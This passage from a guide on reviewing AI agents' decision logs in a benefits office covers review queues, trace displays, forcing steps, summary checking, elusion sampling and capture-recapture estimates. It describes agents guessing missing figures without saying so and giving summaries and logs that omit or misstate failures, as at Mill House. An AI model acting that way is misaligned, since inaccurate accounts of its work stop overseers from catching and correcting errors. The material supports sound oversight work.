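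A high rank can make a reviewer too ready to find an error, but a run of serious errors can make a smaller one seem acceptable. Neither experiment used decision logs, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a benefits office.

Even so, putting suspicious records first is well worth doing. Suppose the queue made reviewers overlook about a fifth of the errors they now recognise, roughly the relative drop that Roegiest and Cormack found. The running example's team would find about 90 errors in its flagged records instead of 112. If it read 2,000 records at random, it would come across four errors and recognise about three of them.

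The office can keep most of the benefit by using the scores to select records but not to set their exact order. The flagger picks the week's 1,700 records, and the software puts those with an urgent deadline in the first batch. It then shuffles the records within each batch and mixes in the 300 random ones without marking them. Shuffling stops reviewers from guessing the answer from a record's place in the queue, and it doesn't change which records the team reads if the team finishes its list.

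### Three studies of how to display a trace

After choosing a case, a reviewer has to find the error in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

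In the first study, participants ran tasks and checked the results. Among finished attempts, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but they didn't reach the correct total either. The agent at Mill House made the same kind of guess about flat 7's rent, and an ordinary-looking list of steps could hide that guess just as well.

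Participants found the display long, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Some checked the trace only if the final answer looked odd. When the agent got a pizza order wrong, its log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed the log although the browser showed two.

In the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished tasks. The original trace was always available beside these displays.

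| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | the agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | a short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's errors may have been easier to spot. Its users also took the longest, which could explain part of the difference.

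When people wrote about their mistakes, they often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not whether it read the right line. Others accepted an answer because the display offered evidence, even though they hadn't opened all of it.

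Participants liked the specification best on average, but some found it disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants turned to the original trace eight times while using the specification, four times while using the flowchart and twice while using the citation display. The eight participants who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the original trace first.

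The third study linked the specification to the full trace. When a participant clicked a requirement, the screen scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted the screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this linked display and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

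The table reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Original display | Linked display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
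| Confidence from 1 to 7, all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so recall did not improve. Accuracy rose by four points only because they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the linked one. The gain is therefore less useful to an office that wants to find errors.

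The intervals are so wide that the linked display could have improved accuracy considerably or reduced it. The 41-second saving could also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers only just excludes zero, but this result is the most worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Reviewers with five minutes for each record would do this less often. The researchers also built the linked display by hand from the agent's own account. A program that had to find the requirements and evidence by itself would make further mistakes.

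### Looking up facts and finding errors

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger time saving. The AgentGUI interface shows an agent's run as a feed of actions, a timeline, a command-line view and a set of output files. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about one trace in AgentGUI and a similar number about another trace in an existing dashboard. The researchers varied the order and which trace appeared in which interface.

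Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they averaged with the dashboard. If the interface made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of that gap. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files and about how the agent had spent its time.

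People answered these questions by looking up facts, and the quiz showed where the relevant information was. A reviewer looking for an error has no such question to start from. At Mill House, a reviewer could quickly find that the agent posted 12 letters and that the system accepted 11 payments, but the hard part is thinking to compare the two numbers.

Faster look-up still helps a reviewer who already suspects something. With five minutes per case, a reviewer could check two suspicions using the dashboard and three using AgentGUI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An interface that makes checking easier may therefore encourage people to do it, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their participants noticed more errors.

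### What to show in an opened case

The specification view shows whether the result meets each requirement, which seems a better starting point than a list of steps. It should mark contradicted requirements differently from those with missing evidence. If the evidence contradicts a requirement, as with the rejected payment for flat 3 at Mill House, something has gone wrong and the office has to repair it. If the evidence is missing, as with the rent for flat 7, the decision may be sound, and the next step is to look for the evidence. A single "failed" mark for both would send the reviewer to the wrong remedy, and a blank would hide flat 7. One participant in the second study praised the specification display because it alone showed what the agent had failed to find.

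Green ticks are riskier because they can make an agent's false claim look verified. The linked display ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it in its trace, even when the report was false. One participant objected that the tick looked "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of such ticks added to participants' false confidence, though they didn't test this separately. The screen can show the evidence instead, such as "Payment system: 11 of 12 accepted". That takes a little longer to read, but the reviewer sees what the check covered.

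One click on any such statement should open its source, with the relevant line highlighted and enough surrounding text to show the context. Participants valued links to the actual websites because a screenshot showed only what the agent had captured. They also saw a weakness in citations. One said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." A reviewer can follow a link to the landlord's list and confirm that flat 7's rent isn't there, but the rent may be in an email the agent never opened. The case page therefore needs a search box for the claimant's whole file as well as links to the agent's evidence.

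Reviewers also need more responses than "accept" and "reject". In the first study, when the agent asked people for approval, they wanted to suggest a third option. In the second, participants could answer that there was not enough information, which was a valid answer for several tasks. With only two buttons, the reviewer of Mill House must either accept the guessed rent or reject ten payments that may be fine. Useful options would include marking part of the task as wrong, asking for missing evidence, and recording that a result was correct but broke a rule.

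### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

hamel.dev suggests showing an automatic evaluator's verdict next to the trace. This saves switching between screens, but reviewers may then look for reasons to agree with it. A forcing step delays the verdict or makes the person think of an objection to it. Medicine and aviation have long used similar devices, such as requiring a doctor to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

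The evidence for forcing steps is encouraging but uneven. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong overrelied on it less often than people who received explanations. People tended to find the most effective steps frustrating, complex or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing steps reduce bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but it also cites a study in which three steps failed. In that study, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and the failure was clearest among those who did not much enjoy effortful thought.

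Simply requiring an answer first may therefore produce a hasty guess. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues give the reviewer more specific work by adapting the US Army's After-Action Review, a structured discussion of what should have happened, what did happen and why, to an agent that plays a strategy game. The reviewer scans the whole game on a timeline, picks a decision that looks important, and writes down what the agent should have done. The reviewer watches what the agent did and opens an explanation of its choice only after writing this answer.

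In a scenario from Tabatabai and colleagues, a reviewer sees the enemy gathering troops on one side of the map and writes down that the agent will respond there. The agent sends its forces to the other side. Because the expectation is written down, the reviewer can't easily decide afterwards that the move made sense. Tabatabai and colleagues report that people found more bugs with this process in earlier studies, but they illustrate the new screen with a scenario instead of testing it.

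A forcing step also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each flagged record in the running example, the team's 8,500 minutes would cover about 1,545 records instead of 1,700. If one in 22 of the dropped records is wrong, the team would see 133 errors instead of 140. It would have to recognise more than 84% of them, up from 80%, to beat its previous total of 112. A good step could plausibly achieve that, but with a tedious one that people click through, the team would catch fewer errors than before.

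The office can start with the decisions that could do the most harm and with short claims that a person can judge unaided. If the screen hid every hint for a long trace, the reviewer would spend most of the five minutes searching. The screen can instead show the letter and the payment record side by side from the start, and hide only the flagger's conclusion, "wrong date". Reviewers then benefit from the flagger's search but judge the evidence themselves.

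### A mock-up of the queue and one case

It is Tuesday afternoon in the benefits office. A strip across the top of the screen accounts for the whole week:

| Decisions | Total | Read | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,700 | 640 | 1,060 |
| Random sample of the rest | 300 | 110 | 190 |
| Not selected for reading | 98,000 | 0 | – |

A reviewer can click any number to see how it divides by type of claim, rule version or claimant group. Below the strip is the current batch:

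| Item | Records | Next deadline | Expected reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of bank account, all to one account | 40 | Payments leave on Thursday | 30 minutes |
| Housing payments, Mill House | 1 | Payments leave on Friday | 8 minutes |
| Disability claim, refused | 1 | Appeal period ends in nine days | 5 minutes |
| Change of address | 1 | Next letter leaves on Friday | 4 minutes |

The bank account item shows the feature that its 40 records share, because the reviewer couldn't otherwise tell why they are grouped. The account may belong to a thief, or to a care home that manages its residents' money. The other items show no score or reason, so the reviewer can't tell whether the disability claim came from the flagger or the random sample.

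When the reviewer opens the record for Mill House, the left side of the screen shows the office's request and its rule about when letters may go out. The middle lists the agent's ten actions, one per line, and clicking a line opens the original log entry. The right side lists the twelve flats, with "right", "wrong" and "can't tell" beside each payment and letter.

The reviewer sees "11 accepted, flat 3 rejected", marks flat 3's payment and letter as wrong, and marks everything else as right. When they save this judgement, the software shows its own checks:

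| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new rent for every flat | Not found for flat 7 | Landlord's list has 11 rents; mailbox search had no results |
| Every payment accepted | Contradicted for flat 3 | Payment system: "claim locked" |
| No letter before acceptance | Contradicted for flat 3 | Posting record: 12 letters |
| Nobody paid twice | Unknown | First attempt timed out; no later search for duplicate payments |
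| Correct amounts | Not checked | "Format valid" covers only the layout of the file |

The reviewer clicks the top row, and the landlord's list opens with the entries for flats 6 and 8 highlighted and no entry for flat 7 between them. A search of the tenants' files doesn't find the rent either. The reviewer changes the judgement on flat 7's payment and letter to "can't tell", and the screen stores the new judgement beside the original.

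The reviewer chooses an action for each problem instead of "accept" or "reject". They ask the landlord what flat 7's rent is, ask the payments team whether the first file went through, and send flat 3's claim to someone who can unlock it. They also draft a correction to the tenant of flat 3. The case then moves to a list of items waiting for replies.

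## Checking the digest against the full record

The reviewer of the Mill House case found the agent's mistakes because the case was in the queue and the screen displayed the right evidence. But if a record drops out between the log and the screen, a summary is wrong, or the flagger misses an error, the office can discover the fault only by going back to the full log. Counting the records comes first because it takes little effort, and because a sample drawn from an incomplete list can't include the missing records.

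### Reconciling the counts

For every decision in the log, the digest should include it or a written rule should exclude it. Anything else is missing. Suppose that in one week the log holds 100,000 decisions, but the totals in the digest add up to 99,400:

| | Records |
|---|---|
| In the log | 100,000 |
| In the digest | 99,400 |
| Excluded by a written rule (test claims) | 450 |
| Missing | 150 |

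Records seldom go missing at random. If the summariser fails on traces too long for it, the 150 missing records will be the longest cases and probably some of the hardest. The office should compare identifiers as well as record counts, because 150 missing records and 150 duplicates would leave the count unchanged. It should also compare the total amount of money in the digest with the total in the full record, which would expose amounts copied wrongly.

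Records that a scanner couldn't open need a separate line in the digest. If the scanner fails on a photographed letter, software may count the claim as "not flagged", although nothing has examined it. American courts ask for something similar when parties to a lawsuit search their files for evidence. In an antitrust case about broiler chickens, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) requires each side to disclose any files it still can't open at the end, for example because of encryption, and any extra rule it used to remove documents before the search.

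The log may be incomplete too. A hash chain can't reveal a decision that nobody logged, so the office also needs a count from outside the log, such as the number of payments on its bank statement.

U.S. Bank shows how much an internal count can miss. From 2009 to 2014, it let people send money through Western Union at its branches. According to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Department of the Treasury v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2018), the bank handled 1.1 million of these transfers in 2012. About half came from non-customers, and the bank never entered those in its software for detecting money laundering. A count inside that software would have shown nothing missing, but comparing it with the branches' totals would have revealed a gap of about half a million transfers.

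The count should also include how many of the flagged items a person opened. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes a review of the same bank's wire transfers in June 2013. The software had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, though some may have been duplicates, and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

### Checking summaries claim by claim

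Even if every record is in the digest, its summary may be wrong. To test a summary, a checker splits it into separate claims and looks for a log entry that supports each one. Applied to the fluent Mill House summary, this gives:

| Claim in the summary | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recalculated the payments | Action 4 | Supported, though flat 7's amount was a guess |
| It validated the payment file | Action 5 | Supported for the format only |
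| It fixed a temporary connection problem | Actions 6 and 7 | Supported for 11 of 12 payments |
| It notified all twelve tenants | Action 9 | Supported |

A hurried checker could pass this summary, because every claim has some basis. The checker therefore has to work in the other direction as well, listing the important events in the log and looking for each one in the summary:

| Important event in the log | In the summary? |
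|---|---|
| The agent found no new rent for flat 7 | No |
| It assumed a rise of 5% | No |
| The payment system rejected flat 3 | No |
| Flat 3's tenant got a letter anyway | No |
| The first attempt may have paid some tenants already | No |

The summary scores four out of four in one direction and zero out of five in the other. The checker should list the events before reading the summary, because the summary could influence which events seem important. Ordinary software can start the list with errors, rejections, empty searches and irreversible actions. The checker then adds assumptions and broken rules, which are harder for software to recognise. Rating each summary as a whole, as Anthropic's staff did, is quicker but doesn't show which claim failed or what is missing.

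When a summary covers many records, software can recalculate each count from the list of records linked to it. A person then needs to check only the wording around the numbers and whether the list is the right one.

This takes too long to do for every summary, so it is reasonable to give the job to a language model once people have measured how often the model is wrong, provided its approval can't close a case by itself. Like a scanner, it should be a different model from the one whose work it checks.

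Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of such a checker. Suppose a model checks 10,000 claims, accepts 9,500 and rejects 500. People then judge 200 claims from each group without seeing the model's verdicts:

| Model's verdict | Claims | People judged | Unsupported among those | Estimated unsupported in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,500 | 200 | 6 | 285 |
| Rejected | 500 | 200 | 160 | 400 |

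The model agrees with people on about 96% of claims. However, the table implies that 685 claims are unsupported, and the model rejected only 400 of those, or 58%. That 58% is a rough estimate, because each of the six unsupported claims found among those the model accepted represents 47.5 claims. The office should therefore judge more accepted claims than rejected ones, especially since model judges can be lenient, like the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study.

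People's labels contain errors too. When one competent team of lawyers or other experts labels documents relevant to a request, a second team agrees about no more than roughly 70% of them, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020). Whether a log entry supports a claim is probably a clearer question than relevance, but the office can't assume that one person's answer is right. Grossman and Cormack suggest using the majority vote of three reviewers, but add that few people do this in practice.

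A cheaper arrangement is to have two people judge each sampled claim separately and a third settle their disagreements. For the routine checks, Dubois and colleagues suggest using several model judges to find cases that are hard to classify, which can then go to a person. People still need to read some claims the models agree on, because several models can accept the same false claim.

### What a clean sample proves

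The flagger's misses are harder to check, because nobody has a list of them. Searchers' own estimates of how much they have found are unreliable. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have reassured them.

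Random readings from the unflagged remainder give a better answer, though a weaker one than people tend to expect. In the running example, the team reads 300 of the 98,300 unflagged records each week. Suppose all 300 turn out to be sound. If a share *p* of the unflagged records is wrong, the chance that one random reading is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* readings are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

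(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have never seen a certain complication and might conclude that it never happens. They apply the rule to samples of more than 30 patients.

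If the team reads 300 unflagged records and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. That allows about 983 errors among the 98,300 unflagged records, nearly five times as many as the whole week contains. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need to read about 3,000 records without finding an error, which would take 250 hours, and about 98 errors could still remain.

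The team should also expect a clean sample. There are 60 errors among the 98,300 unflagged records, so the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is (1 − 60/98,300)^300, or about 83%. If the flagger missed 120 errors instead, the sample would still be clean about 69% of the time. A clean week is therefore only weak evidence that the flagger works.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every error they read. If they recognise 80%, then 300 readings count as only 240, and the limit rises to 1.25%, or about 1,230 errors. Seeded cases can show the real recognition rate.

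Lawyers often request a sample with "a 2% margin of error", which comes to about 2,400 documents. Grossman and Cormack call this a misunderstanding when the documents being sought are rare. In the running example, two percentage points of the unflagged remainder would be 1,966 records, more than 30 times the number of errors there. If a sample of 2,400 contained no errors, the upper limit would be much tighter, at about 123 errors. Grossman and Cormack's limits are slightly more cautious than those from the rule of three. For 1,600 readings with no errors, they give 0.23% instead of 0.19%, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves a 2.5% chance at the upper end instead of 5%.

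The office can combine readings from several weeks if neither the system nor the flagger changed in that time. Ten weeks at 300 readings a week give 3,000. If someone replaced the model in week six, the earlier readings provide little evidence about the new one, and the count has to start again.

### Reading just below the threshold

The team will find misses faster if it looks where they are more common. In the running example, the 3,300 records just below the threshold contain 30 errors, or one in 110. If the team reads 300 of these records, it can expect to find about 2.7 errors and has only about a 6% chance of finding none.

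Banks test the software that flags possible money laundering in the same way. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes a below-the-line test, in which the bank lowers a threshold and analysts review the extra alerts. If some of them call for a suspicious activity report, which a bank files with the authorities, the bank may lower the threshold permanently. In an above-the-line test, the bank checks what it would lose by raising the threshold. The benefits office could run this second test without extra reading, because its reviewers have already opened those records. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one would drop 1,100 flags and the 50 errors among them.

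U.S. Bank's software applied 22 rules to customers' transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. For five years from 2007, investigators examined samples of the cases just below those caps, a practice called below-the-line testing. In November 2011, staff reviewed a year of results. FinCEN reports that an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report, while the U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%.

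The caps were indefensible at either figure, because up to half or more of the sampled cases at U.S. Bank needed reporting. By contrast, a benefits office might reasonably leave records unread if one in 110 is wrong and its reviewers are busy with records more likely to contain errors. Some U.S. Bank employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators and had set the caps to match what they could handle. Instead of lowering the thresholds, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

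A consultant later repeated the exercise on samples of accounts below the limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of 68 accounts from the capped rules and 21 of 97 from the bank's general scoring program. The bank's penalty was $185 million, and FinCEN separately fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Deloitte warns that wanting to keep costs low can influence how people judge the extra alerts from a test. It would be safer for someone who doesn't manage the review budget to judge those alerts and decide whether the tests continue.

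Below-the-line tests can't reveal errors that receive low scores. In the running example, the other 30 missed errors are scattered among 95,000 records further down. One of those errors might be a decision based on a forged letter.

The tests can also miss records with high scores if another rule hides them. Once an account at U.S. Bank had triggered an alert, none of the 22 rules could raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to a review of just three rules in 2013, cited by FinCEN, the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An office that suppresses repeated flags should draw a separate sample from the records it suppressed.

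### Weighting the samples

An office can use stratified sampling, dividing the unflagged records into groups, or strata, and reading a larger share of some groups than of others. It then has to weight the results, because each record it reads stands for fewer records in a group where it reads a larger share.

Suppose the team takes 200 of its 300 weekly readings from the 3,300 records just below the threshold and 100 from the other 95,000. It finds two errors, both just below the threshold. Each reading from that group represents 3,300 ÷ 200, or 16.5 records, so the two errors imply about 33, close to the true figure of 30. If the team forgot the weights and applied the rate of two errors in 300 readings to all 98,300 records, its estimate would be about 655.

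Reading more records from one group makes the error estimate for the others less precise. With 100 clean readings from the other 95,000 records, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, or 2,850 errors. If the team had drawn all 300 readings at random from the entire remainder and found no errors, the limit would have been 983. A single error among the 100 readings would also add about 950 errors to the estimate, so the estimate would vary widely from week to week.

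Reviewers can also group records by category instead of score. Dubois and colleagues advise reading more from categories that are rare but critical, such as mental health crises in a collection of chatbot conversations. In the benefits office, the 1,000 claims with foreign-language documents contain 80 errors. If the flagger catches 70% of those, it misses 24. Fewer than 1,000 of these claims are unflagged, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them should find two or three of the missed errors.

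Some of the records people read must still be drawn at random from all the unflagged ones. Somebody has to suspect a problem with foreign-language documents before sampling them as a group, and a below-the-line test relies on scores from the flagger it is meant to check. Random sampling gives every unflagged record a chance of being read by a person, including those with errors nobody expected. Reading 100 a week gives a sample of 5,200 in a year. If all of them were clean and nothing else had changed, the upper limit on the error rate among unflagged records would be just under 0.06%.

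### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about samples like these in court. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. A side may have millions of documents to search, so it uses keywords or trained software to pick out those likely to be relevant. The documents left behind are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is the elusion rate. An elusion test estimates that rate from a random sample of the null set.

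The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) settled a dispute over whether to check the documents a keyword search left out. Both sides in a lawsuit over the price of the drug Acthar had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted the drug company to sample the documents that matched no keyword, hand over any relevant ones, and then discuss whether to change the search terms. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of how much it would be. The judge found the check reasonable and proportionate, noting that it was already a normal part of reviews that use trained software.

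The sample in the plaintiffs' proposal had the familiar 2% margin of error. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* sets a larger default sample of 6,000 documents for testing a keyword search. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any type of document that makes up 0.05% or more of the null set. The benefits team would need 500 hours to read that many documents. The protocol adds that if checking an exclusion costs more than the exclusion saves, reviewing the excluded documents is better.

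ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reports that elusion tests are becoming the preferred check, partly because other measures need very large samples when relevant documents are rare. But an elusion rate can look excellent even when the search was poor. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. A review selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of them are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 it did not select, so the elusion rate is only 5%, even though the review missed 45% of the relevant documents.

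The problem is worse when errors are rarer. The flagger in the running example has an elusion rate of 0.06% and misses 30% of the errors. Switching it off would raise the rate to only 0.2%. The office should therefore convert the elusion rate into a number of missed errors and compare that with the number found.

Elusion tests also miss errors that reviewers saw but failed to recognise. According to ACEDS, sampling only the null set can overestimate recall, and it is better to also sample the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. The order in the chicken case does this with 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a person marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that software excluded before anyone read them. An expert judges the 3,000 mixed documents without knowing which group each came from.

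The benefits office could copy this design over ten weeks, using its 300 extra readings a week. Suppose the second reader agrees with all 500 confirmed errors, and finds nine errors among the flagged records that reviewers had cleared and one among the unflagged records:

| Group | Records in ten weeks | Second readings | Wrong | Each reading stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
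| Reviewer confirmed an error | 1,120 | 500 | 500 | 2.24 | 1,120 |
| Reviewer cleared the flag | 15,880 | 500 | 9 | 31.76 | 286 |
| No flag | 983,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 491.5 | 492 |

The estimated total is 1,898 errors. The office found 1,120, so its estimated recall for flagging and reviewing together is about 59%. The true figure in the example is 56%. But the estimate depends heavily on that one unflagged record. Estimated recall would have been 80% if the second reader had found no errors in the last group, and 47% if the reader had found two. All three results are quite likely.

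Reading more records would improve the estimate only slowly. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that to estimate recall to within five percentage points, a random sample must contain about 385 relevant documents. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the benefits office would have to read about 192,500 records, almost two weeks of decisions, to find 385 errors. It will have to accept a rough estimate of what the flagger misses. The middle row is far more reliable, and the office could learn from it within a few months that reviewers are clearing too many flags.

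### Comparing two detectors

If the office has two detectors that look for errors in different ways, it can estimate the number of errors with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks.

Suppose the flagger finds the usual 140 errors, and another scanner, working separately, finds 100. Reviewers confirm all of these errors and see that 70 appear on both lists. The flagger therefore caught 70 of the scanner's 100 errors. If it catches 70% of all errors, and it found 140, the total must be 200:

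140 × 100 ÷ 70 = 200

Between them, the detectors found 170 different errors out of an estimated 200, so about 30 remain. The office reaches this estimate without reading thousands of error-free records at random, although reviewers must open everything the second scanner flags. The estimated total depends on how many errors both detectors found. If both had found 60 of the same errors, the estimate would have been 233, and with 80 it would have been 175.

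The method's weakness is that it assumes an error missed by one detector is no more likely to be missed by the other. Suppose 40 of the 200 errors come from forged letters that neither detector can recognise. The lists would share about 88 of the other 160 errors by chance, so the formula would give 140 × 100 ÷ 88, or about 159, which leaves out the errors from forged letters. Two language models that read the same summaries are likely to have errors that neither can recognise.

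Detectors that specialise in different errors make the estimate too high. If one mainly checks amounts and the other mainly checks addresses, they might find only 20 of the same errors, and the formula would give 700.

The office should therefore choose two detectors that look for the same errors using different evidence. One might read the claimant's letters while the other compares payments with last year's. Successful appeals can serve as a second list for wrongful refusals, but not for overpayments, because few people appeal against being paid too much. It is hard to rule out that both detectors miss the same errors, so an estimate of 200 should be read as "probably at least 200". Of these checks, only random readings could turn up a forged letter by luck.

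### After a miss turns up

In about one week in six, the random sample of 300 records will include an error that the flagger missed. One error in 300 suggests 328 errors among the unflagged records, but the 95% interval, from about 8 to 1,800, is too wide to justify a new threshold. The record containing the error is more informative than this estimate because it shows how the system went wrong.

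Suppose the missed record is a letter dated 03/05. The claimant meant 3 May, but the agent read it as 5 March, and the office stopped a payment two months early. The flagger gave the record a low score because both dates were plausible.

The team should search for similar cases before it changes the flagger. It can query the log for every letter with a date that could be read as either day-first or month-first, then have a scanner compare the date the agent used with the rest of the file. The search should go back to the day the agent started reading dates this way, which may be long before the week of the sample.

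U.S. Bank had to make such a search on a large scale after a regulator's order in 2015. It re-examined transactions from the six months before it corrected each fault, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. The Department of Justice notes that the bank did not search earlier periods, although the same faults existed then and a search would have found more.

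The office then has to correct the decisions. It should pay the people it underpaid and tell them what happened, including those whose claims have closed and those who never complained. A claimant who lost two months' money because of a misread date may have assumed that the office was right.

Decisions about changing the flagger should wait until then. If missed errors cluster just below the threshold, lowering it may help. But catching an error with a low score, such as the misread date, would require lowering the threshold so far that tens of thousands of sound records were flagged too. A new rule for ambiguous dates would catch the same error with far fewer flags.

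Whoever changes the threshold should record the old and new settings, the date, the reason, the sample that prompted the change and the expected number of extra flags. Otherwise, a later rise in flags could look like a rise in errors. The team should keep the same record when it decides to leave the threshold alone, so that an auditor can see what the team knew at the time.

The team can run the new rule over old logs to see how many flags it raises, but it needs fresh records to test whether the rule works, because the rule will certainly catch the cases that inspired it. The court's order in the chicken case requires the parties to continue the review and repeat the validation, as warranted, if the sample suggests that many important documents are still missing. Under the order, marginal documents and duplicates of those already found count for little, and no recall figure is decisive.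 An office could likewise tolerate a few missed five-dollar errors, but reopen a whole category of decisions after finding one family that had wrongly lost its housing payment.

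## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

In the running example, reviewers open 140 wrong records a week and clear 28 of them. The evidence against those 28 decisions is available, so better flagging won't help. Reviewers may stop looking too soon because errors are rare, lose concentration during a long session, or let the software's verdict replace their own. Their job may also give them no real chance to disagree.

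### Rare errors are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Their participants searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

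The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching each image sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists, who miss up to 30% of cancers. In more than a third of these misses, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Radiologists also work at a prevalence close to the benefits office's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and the office has two serious errors per 1,000 decisions.

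The flagger therefore helps reviewers stay attentive as well as saving them time, because it raises the share of wrong records they see from 0.2% to 8.2%. Attention is most at risk with the 300 random records a week, because a team that read them as a separate batch would rarely find an error. Mixing them unmarked into the queue also helps with attention, since about 7% of the whole queue is then wrong and reviewers can't tell which records are probably sound. Nobody seems to have tested this with decision logs, and reading a letter differs from scanning a picture, but mixing the records takes no extra work.

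Reviewers may miss a rare kind of error even when a queue contains many errors. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for any member of a category at the same time. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 5% and 37.5%, respectively. A reviewer who mostly finds outdated benefit rates could similarly overlook a forged letter.

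The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms.

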